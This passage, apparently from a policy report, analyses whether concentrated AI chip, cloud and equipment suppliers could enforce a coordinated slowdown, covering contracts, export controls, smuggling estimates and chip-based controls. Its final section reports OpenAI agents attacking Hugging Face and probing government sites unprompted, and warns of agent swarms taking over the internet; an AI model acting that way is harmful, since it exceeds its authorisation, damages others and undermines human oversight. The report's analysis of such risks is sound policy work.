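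| Chip design | Nvidia, over 80% of graphics processors for AI (2025) | AMD, or chips designed by cloud companies | One or two years, longer if software has to change |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, over 60% together (2025) | Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX | Months if someone has idle capacity, otherwise years |
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI; no reliable shares | Each other | Weeks for many customers |

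The OECD did not formally define these markets, and different boundaries would change the shares. Nvidia's figure covers only graphics processors, so it excludes the specialised chips that Google and Amazon design. The cloud figure covers all cloud computing, much of which is unrelated to AI. TSMC's share may understate its importance, because its managers said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy calculation, used its technology.

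Chip designers also depend on specialised design software. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens together have over 60% of that market. A designer that lost access could keep making its existing chips, so a cut-off would mainly delay its next generation.

Market positions are less settled among developers than in the other layers of the AI supply chain. According to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), OpenAI had a clear technical lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. xAI produced one of the three highest-ranked models 17 months after its founding.

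The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from June, describes the same trend. It finds that the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price grew from two to eight in three years, and that most held such a position for only a few months. Since a cheap, modest model can qualify, fewer than eight developers may be able to train the most advanced models. If all eight did matter to a slowdown, the simple formula from price competition would give a critical discount factor of 0.875, compared with 0.75 for four developers.

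Every new developer has to buy or rent chips from the concentrated layers of the supply chain above it. A restriction at TSMC would therefore affect most newcomers automatically, while an agreement among developers may need to add new members every year.

### A map of 4,520 organisations

Cen and colleagues tried to measure dependence across the whole chain by counting relationships instead of sales. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google, month by month, for news of their partnerships, investments and other deals between November 2022 and October 2026. A language model read each page twice and recorded who supplied, funded or owned whom. Merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that rarely appeared left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 records by hand and confirmed 45. Four had sources they could not check, and one gave the wrong status for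 a real relationship.

Google has the most links, with 1,345, followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). TSMC ranks furthest upstream among the well-connected organisations, and government agencies and corporate customers rank near the downstream end.

Cen and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' shares. A monopoly scores 1, and two equal firms score 0.5. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Computing hardware is the most concentrated part of the network, with a score of 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal firms. Models score 0.036, equivalent to about 28.

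These scores make hardware look far more competitive than it is. If Nvidia sells 80% of the graphics processors for AI, its share alone adds 0.64 to the index for that market, which is more than the 0.5 that two equal firms would produce. The results differ partly because the map covers a broader market and partly because it counts small and huge deals equally. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting firms by revenue would probably show more concentration.

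Counting links also favours companies with many customers over companies that are hard to replace. In hardware, Nvidia has links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster of close partners, and TSMC has 27. But Nvidia and most of its rivals depend on TSMC to make their chips. A regulator that used link counts to choose enforcement points would overlook some of the best ones.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their measures support this, because the most connected firms hold a growing share of the links. But the number of equal firms that would give the same concentration has also grown, which suggests that concentration is falling, so the trend is less clear than the level.

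The map is more useful for showing how the companies group together. OpenAI and Microsoft are in one cluster with AMD and Oracle, and Anthropic and Amazon are in another. But about 55% of links cross between clusters. If Microsoft and its partners agreed to restrain OpenAI, OpenAI would already have business relationships with other suppliers.

### From partnerships to integration

An earlier study, *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024), traced how this structure developed by examining 25 leading companies, all 300 pairs among them, about 80 large mergers and acquisitions, and about 40 antitrust cases. Aguirre found that firms came to dominate their own layers mainly by growing, not by buying competitors. Lithography and chip manufacturing companies bought or invested in their suppliers. Cloud companies and AI labs mostly formed partnerships instead of merging.

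Antitrust authorities had rarely intervened. The main exception was the FTC's challenge to Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose designs many chip makers license. The FTC argued that Nvidia could deny those designs to its competitors, and the companies abandoned the deal.

Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes a competitive chain as one with many rivals in each layer and no company active in more than one. AI companies are increasingly active in several layers. In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, was already a leader in chip design, cloud computing and models, while Anthropic only made models. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, and the French developer Mistral has begun to look for computing capacity of its own.

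The OECD's 2026 brief calls the risks to competition "real, persistent and expected to intensify", despite falling prices for AI models. The OECD is concerned that integrated companies will favour their own products and lock in customers, so it asks governments to scrutinise partnerships and make it easier for new firms to get computing power. If governments succeed, suppliers will have less power over developers, including less power to enforce a slowdown. Aguirre similarly noted in 2024 that slowing AI to reduce its risks could conflict with policies meant to increase competition.

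### What each developer owns and rents

| Developer | Chips | Data centres | Outside capacity | Investors that also supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own, also uses Nvidia's | Owns a major cloud | SpaceX | None; it invests in Anthropic |
| xAI | Nvidia | Owned by its parent, SpaceX | None known | Nvidia |
| Meta | Designs some, buys Nvidia's | Owns them | Google | None known |
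| OpenAI | Mainly Nvidia, with a supply deal from AMD | Mostly rents | Microsoft, Oracle | Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Uses its suppliers' chips | Rents, plans its own | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX | Google, Amazon |

Google is the most integrated company. If Nvidia refused to supply it, Google could continue with its own chips, Tensor Processing Units, although it would still need an outside factory to make them. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, run clouds and train models, but they matter to a slowdown mainly because they supply Anthropic and OpenAI.

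OpenAI once depended on Microsoft alone for cloud computing. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and the map by Cen and colleagues links the two companies in all 48 months it covers. OpenAI has since signed a $300 billion agreement with Oracle and promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft. By April 2026 the Microsoft partnership was no longer exclusive. Microsoft could still hurt OpenAI by cutting off its services, but that might no longer stop OpenAI's work.

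Anthropic has spread its business further across cloud companies, and it wants to depend less on them. Its plans include data centres of its own, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Owning data centres would weaken any future enforcement by cloud companies.

### Rivals that rent to each other

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now rents computing power to two of its competitors. It first had trouble connecting Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with a mixture of chips, to its other sites, so it leased the site to Anthropic instead (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). In June it signed a deal with Google, which will pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia processors from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion if the contract runs its full term, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu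 (2026, *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议*).

Anthropic's lease with SpaceX has grown quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings with US regulators. In June, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 processors. By October, it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by sometime in 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

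The commitment is much smaller than the headline figure because either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Both contracts could therefore be over by the end of May, when Anthropic would have paid about $19 billion for the six months of full service.

This gives SpaceX a strong threat, but one that would take months to carry out. In the running example, delaying the cut-off from one period to four raises the critical discount factor from 0.444 to 0.816. If each period is a month, the higher figure applies to a supplier that detects cheating within a month and then gives three months' notice. A patient developer would still comply if only ordinary profits were at stake, but three extra months of training could give it a decisive lead. A slowdown would therefore need contracts that let the supplier suspend service immediately after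 a breach.

*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX earns more than half its money from renting compute to the two companies, and Musk has warned that renting might become more profitable than developing new AI. That gives SpaceX less reason to favour its own models, but it would also lose more by cutting off a customer.

SpaceX told regulators in June that it could "easily" find other customers for the capacity because computing power was so scarce. If so, cutting off a developer would cost a supplier little in today's market. In a coordinated slowdown, however, the other developers would also be limiting their training, so a supplier would find fewer buyers for the capacity it took away from a developer that cheated.

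### Shareholders, lenders and minimum payments

Many suppliers also invest in the developers that buy from them. Built In, a technology news site, calls this circular financing because the money returns to the investor as purchases. The American Prospect (2026), a magazine, describes a January 2025 FTC report on how these deals work in the cloud business. A cloud company invests billions in a developer, partly as credits for its own services. The developer spends the credits on training, and the cloud company records the spending as revenue.

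Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale show that its suppliers are also among its shareholders and lenders, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon caps its stake at 12%. The chip company Broadcom finances $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

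An enforcer that owns part of a developer has less incentive to catch it cheating. Suppose a developer could win the prize of 500 from the earlier example by racing in secret. A cloud company with 12% of its shares would gain 60 from the win, so it would have a reason to be slow to detect the cheating. Funding tied to revenue could also discourage the developer from slowing down, if delaying a model meant missing a target and receiving less money.

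Developers have also promised suppliers large payments. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). In an amended filing in November, Anthropic reported total purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of that in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it spent 55% of that on compute and infrastructure.

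Fixed payments don't necessarily make a developer more likely to cheat. They reduce its profit by the same amount whether it complies, cheats or races, so they cancel out of the compliance condition. A developer could also use idle training capacity to serve customers. Fixed payments become dangerous if a slowdown leaves the developer unable to pay them, because cartels were more likely to break up when a member could not cover its interest. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic can't leave its largest suppliers.

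Under these contracts, a cloud company still collects its minimum payment if Anthropic chooses to train less, so a voluntary slowdown would cost the company little at first. But Anthropic pays only as the capacity arrives, so a cloud company that withheld capacity to punish a breach of a slowdown agreement would lose that money.

### China's partly separate chain

Chinese developers use a different mix of suppliers. In 2025 Nvidia had an estimated 54% of the Chinese market for AI accelerators and Huawei 28%, according to the OECD's paper from that year. Alibaba and Baidu have also begun to make their own accelerators. Large Chinese companies still want American chips when they can get them. At the end of 2025, TikTok's owner ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, roughly a sixth more than in 2025, if the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 model in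 China.

China has gone further in replacing Nvidia than in replacing the companies upstream of it. According to the OECD, ASML supplies lithography machines to every manufacturer of AI accelerators. The only companies that make high-bandwidth memory at scale are South Korean and American. A Chinese developer could turn to Huawei if Nvidia stopped selling to it, but Chinese factories would have no equivalent source of new lithography machines if ASML stopped supplying them.

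A restriction at ASML would also take longer to work. A factory that can't buy another machine can still use the ones it has, and the chips it has already made stay in data centres for years. Withholding equipment could therefore limit the growth of China's computing power over several years, but it would do little to stop a Chinese developer from training a model next month.

The map by Cen and colleagues puts DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei in the same cluster, which fits the idea of a separate chain. However, they searched from San Francisco and found mainly English-language sources, so they probably missed many links between Chinese companies. That is a serious gap for predicting whether those companies could supply each other after a cut-off.

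### Private contracts and the speed of substitution

Public documents leave out much of what an enforcer would need to know. SpaceX's filings since its June prospectus don't name Anthropic, but they mention a "Customer B" that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic. Outsiders learned the new terms of the lease only because Anthropic had to describe them while preparing to sell shares. A developer that doesn't sell shares to the public can usually keep such contracts private.

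Investment announcements can also be misleading. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but in February 2026 its chief executive said the figure was "never a commitment", and another report put the likely investment at about $20 billion. In June, West (2026) told the Senate banking committee that AI companies increasingly pay for infrastructure through complex and opaque financial arrangements. An investor with a hidden stake in a developer could wrongly appear neutral if it refereed an agreement to slow down.

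Market shares and counts of links don't measure how quickly a developer could replace a supplier. In a rare example, Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would lease Colossus from SpaceX, which was to phase in the capacity over May and June. Anthropic could add hundreds of thousands of processors within about two months because a rival happened to have a data centre it couldn't use well. Otherwise, it would have had to wait for a new site, which can take years to build. How hard a developer is to restrain could therefore change from year to year, depending on whether other companies have spare capacity.

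### Power without the will to use it

A large market share gives a supplier the power to enforce a slowdown but not a reason to. Nvidia has that power, at least over developers without their own chips, but it keeps more than 70% of its revenue after the direct costs of its products, so it gives up a lot of profit when it refuses a customer. It has also invested in xAI and promised to buy, until 2032, any capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave can't sell. If a slowdown left CoreWeave's data centres idle, Nvidia could lose chip sales and also have to pay for the unused capacity.

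Google, Amazon and Microsoft have another conflict of interest, since all three train their own models and have invested in developers that rent computing capacity from them. ASML also has a small interest in AI development through Mistral. It invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11% of the company and an advisory role in its strategy.

TSMC looks the most neutral. It makes chips for nearly all the competing designers, and it doesn't appear in any of the eight groups of close or circular relationships that Cen and colleagues describe. Those groups are only examples, so this is weak evidence that TSMC has no such ties. Its main drawback as an enforcer is that it can limit only new chips. Limiting them would also reduce its profits, unless scarcity raised prices enough to make up for the lost volume.

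Suppliers could change their minds if they came to fear the technology or expected to profit from a cap. A government can also order them to refuse customers they would rather serve, as the United States has done with chip sales to China.

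## Export controls as a test of enforcement through chip suppliers

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest real test of whether a few dominant suppliers can hold back the developers that depend on them, but they are very different from a coordinated slowdown. The US government compels the suppliers to take part, and Nvidia has lobbied to sell more chips to China. The controls do not limit American developers, because the aim is to keep them ahead. Chinese developers get nothing in return for slowing down, so they have more reason to evade the controls than they would if their rivals were also holding back. The controls can therefore show how well suppliers keep chips from a determined buyer, but not how developers would behave under a limit they had all agreed to.

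### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, unrelated to the Bank for International Settlements) runs the controls. Its first rules covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A year later the bureau extended the equipment controls beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the main foreign equipment makers, introduced their own controls in 2023. In December 2024 the bureau tightened the equipment rules again and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

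In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. By May the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). That decision left doubt about whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, and Quartz (2026) reported that some subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's best chips without licences. In May 2026, BIS (2026) said in guidance that the licence requirement had never lapsed.

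Meanwhile the bureau had loosened the rules for direct sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. The law firm Baker McKenzie says these include Nvidia's H200 and lists independent testing in the United States among the conditions. The rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers. Even so, Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

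### Nvidia tightens its own checks

In July 2026 Nvidia removed more than half of the Asian customers it had authorised to buy its advanced chips. It had drawn up an internal white list to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, according to three anonymous sources cited in *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026). *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also vetted buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more strictly. A supplier can thus refuse customers whom the law would let it serve, and a slowdown enforced by suppliers would also require such refusals.

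Nvidia's earlier dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, are less encouraging. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

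The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, about a year after the audit. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, cites reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. A supplier with billions of dollars in sales at stake has little reason to hurry an inquiry into its own customer. A developer racing in secret could make a lot of progress in a year.

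### The November rule and the shipment halt

Until late 2026, the controls mainly governed where chips went. A Chinese developer could legally rent the same chips in another country if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to prevent this, and stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

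According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the shipper knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips that change hands or use after the original sale, so an operator can't buy them for a local customer and later switch them to a Chinese one without a licence.

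The rule took effect on 19 November. Operators that were already renting above the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable.

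Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). It then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report of 26 November carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, told buyers that Nvidia would not let their existing orders ship (Gupta, 2026, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*). Nobody outside the companies knew whether the halt was temporary.

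The halt came a week after the rule took effect, so a dominant supplier can cut off whole countries quickly once a government has made serving them more burdensome. But a country-wide halt also affects buyers with no Chinese customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had put loans for such projects on hold.

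### How many chips got through

Researchers estimate chip smuggling from gaps in other records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, since smugglers have to hide shipments from Malaysian officials but have much less reason to hide them from Chinese ones. However, customs records of the same trade often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

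Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, found a much larger mismatch. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. This is partly because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so Nanos and colleagues used prices to identify AI servers. Servers linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, a price that only AI servers reach. The researchers estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that comes to about 220,000 chips.

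*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Adding the two estimates gives roughly 670,000. Nanos and colleagues also say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, depending on the model, that would be 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. The methods therefore disagree by a factor of about two at most, although they share some of the same trade records and all depend on guesses about what was inside the boxes. But in May 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

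Some court cases suggest that inspectors could help detect smuggling by asking where a buyer plans to run its servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok company in that case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total.

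Renting chips abroad may matter as much as smuggling them. Grunewald estimates that the two together supply almost half of China's AI computing power. If he is right, the controls failed to reach a very large part of the computing power they were meant to restrict, although the rest may have been much smaller than it would have been without them.

### What a cut-off reaches

Whether a developer buys or rents chips matters because the chips it already owns, its installed base, keep working after deliveries stop. Suppose a developer owns 100 units of chips and plans to add 60 over the next year. A chip embargo leaves it with 100 instead of 160, or 37.5% less computing power than it planned, but it can go on training. If it rents all 100 units, a cloud provider can cut it to zero. If it owns 40 and rents 60, a cloud provider can cut it to 40. Smuggling weakens the embargo in proportion to the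 share of blocked chips that arrive anyway. If a third of them do, the developer that owns 100 units reaches 120.

Better algorithms also weaken the embargo. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At that rate, the developer's 100 units can do the work of 160 after a little over five months, so the embargo delays it by about that long. But a rival that did get its 160 units would use the same algorithms and keep its 60% advantage.

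Export controls can therefore succeed at preserving a lead while the embargoed developer keeps improving. A slowdown has to limit how far every developer gets, so a freeze on new chips would need to be much stricter, or to come with a cut in the computing power developers already use, since better algorithms can't help a cloud tenant with no chips at all.

The November rule brings the controls closer to the power a cloud provider has, but it leaves gaps. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold. This would work for many small experiments, but not for a large training run, which needs its chips close together. Nanos and colleagues also point out that American law does not stop Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad.

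The Chinese developer Moonshot may be the clearest example of how losing rented chips would affect a developer. It expects that losing access entirely would double the gap between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Moonshot has some interest in persuading officials that the rule does serious harm, but also in reassuring investors that it doesn't.

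### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It combined results from many benchmarks into one scale and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each new American high score. The method counts only released models, so it leaves out any that American companies keep for internal use.

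A seven-month gap is smaller than the difference in computing power alone would suggest. Rhodium Group estimates that the computing power installed in the United States is six or seven times what Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. If better algorithms double what a chip can do every eight months, a sixfold difference equals nearly 21 months of algorithmic progress. The gap may be only seven months partly because American companies divide their chips among more rival developers and use many of them to serve customers, so the largest training runs may differ by less than the national totals. Chinese developers can also learn from published American research and train their models on the answers of American ones.

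None of this shows how large the gap would be without the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. That is direct evidence that the controls hurt at least one strong developer, yet in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the American frontier. A supplier's restriction can hurt a developer and still leave it within a year of the leaders.

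### Chips that report where they are

Officials have turned to location verification to reduce the number of chips that go missing. The simplest version uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes at most ten milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in China, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow.

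The technology is fairly close to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind that customers could choose to install. Compulsory checks would be harder. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, and inspectors would have to decide how long a chip can go without responding, since it may just be under repair. A thief who extracted the secret key could answer the checks from anywhere. For such reasons, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose report Tavenner discusses, treat location checks as a limited tool.

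The largest limit of location checks is that they find smuggled chips but not rented ones. A Megaspeed server in Southeast Asia would pass every check even while Alibaba used it from Hangzhou. Location would matter even less in a slowdown among developers that can legally own chips, because compliance would depend on what the chips were doing.

Other proposals therefore limit use. Under one, a chip runs at full speed only with a signed licence that its maker renews every few months. Like a cloud provider, the maker could then cut a developer that owns 100 units to zero by refusing to renew the licence. Another proposal limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that small groups can serve customers but can't combine for a large training run. A more ambitious design puts a tamper-resistant processor beside the chip to check each job against agreed rules. This is the idea behind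 the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees mentioned earlier.

Current AI chips already have much of the basic technology for built-in controls, such as secure start-up and encrypted processing. Engineers designed it mainly to protect the owner from outsiders, but in a slowdown it would need to withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory and months to work. Such controls would also affect only new chips at first. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and nobody retired any, a control built into every new chip would cover half the stock after one year and three quarters after two.

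Nvidia objects to the whole approach. Its chief security officer argued in August 2025 that a kill switch or back door would be a gift to hackers, since anyone who found it could disable the world's AI systems. The objection is stronger against remote shutdown than against a licence that expires, but a failure in the renewal system could still shut down a hospital's computers. Buyers would also worry about who held the keys. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether one of its chips already had a back door, which Nvidia denied. An American enforcement device could push foreign buyers towards chips without one, unless several governments controlled the keys jointly.

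### Whether controls build a rival supply chain

Huang and other critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chips. Nvidia's share of AI accelerator server sales in China fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese companies had 41%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). The OECD's figure for Nvidia is close, at 54%.

Market share exaggerates the change in some ways. When the law stops a leading seller from offering its best products, its rivals gain share even if their chips are no better. The figures also probably leave out smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022, so part of the growth would have happened anyway. But losing access to the best foreign chips very likely gave Chinese buyers an extra reason to try domestic ones.

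Rhodium Group's scenarios help to show how much the argument matters. They project how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies in 2030:

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese rentals going through large American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling and rentals, with no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

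Strict controls leave the larger gap in both columns. Critics claim that strict controls also move China from the left column (slow growth) to the right (fast growth). If strict controls always led to fast growth and loose ones to slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. So in these scenarios, even the strongest version of the critics' argument only cancels the benefit of strict controls by 2030. Rhodium Group's strict case depends on real enforcement, though, and the firm considers a muddled middle path most likely.

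Suppliers' leverage over Chinese developers could weaken after 2030. A supplier's threat works only while the customer has no alternative, and each use of the threat gives the customer a reason to find one. China is furthest behind in the machines that make the chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for producing them was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If such a machine succeeded, ASML and the companies that depend on it could no longer hold Chinese developers to a limit.

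In a slowdown, suppliers could avoid some of this damage by threatening to withhold chips rather than withholding them from the start. A developer that still receives chips on agreed terms has less reason to pay for an inferior substitute than one that has already lost access. Export controls have already cut off some developers, so suppliers have lost part of this advantage before any agreement to slow down exists.

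Export controls may also be a condition for a slowdown. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can accept limits on the pace of its own developers only if China slows in parallel.

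## The 2026 attempt by AI developers to slow down together

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already made a pause conditional on what foreign rivals do. Fortune (2026) reported this as a call for a pause. But a developer can hold that position indefinitely without pausing, because no company can meet the condition alone.

Anthropic's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people driving each step. The company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and warned that people could find it harder to control systems that build their own successors. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the research group Internet Governance Project replied that people had given similar warnings in 2023, and that humanity was still around and American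 unemployment was only 4.3%. This is a fair point about past forecasts, but it doesn't address whether AI has since begun to speed up its own development.

### Statements and proposals from July to November

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development. The statement did not ask any company to slow down. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

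Some signers added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge would help most if the AI race is an assurance game.

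The signers also wanted only a mild slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, one of the signers, said most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". AI progress could therefore keep accelerating during a slowdown that met their aims.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

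He proposed three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of AI development, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

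Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" the same day. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Hassabis endorsed the call too. In a longer reply, Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The promise to admit outside evaluators was the most concrete. Nobody named a limit on training or a date when it would start, and vague messages had done little to help firms collude in laboratory experiments.

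*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that two weeks later, President Donald Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. That same week, he had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. Amodei later credited the White House with setting up an incident hotline with China. He welcomed its Accord on Super Intelligence for recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration therefore supported some monitoring but rejected a limit on pace, and it dismissed the developers' request for an antitrust exemption.

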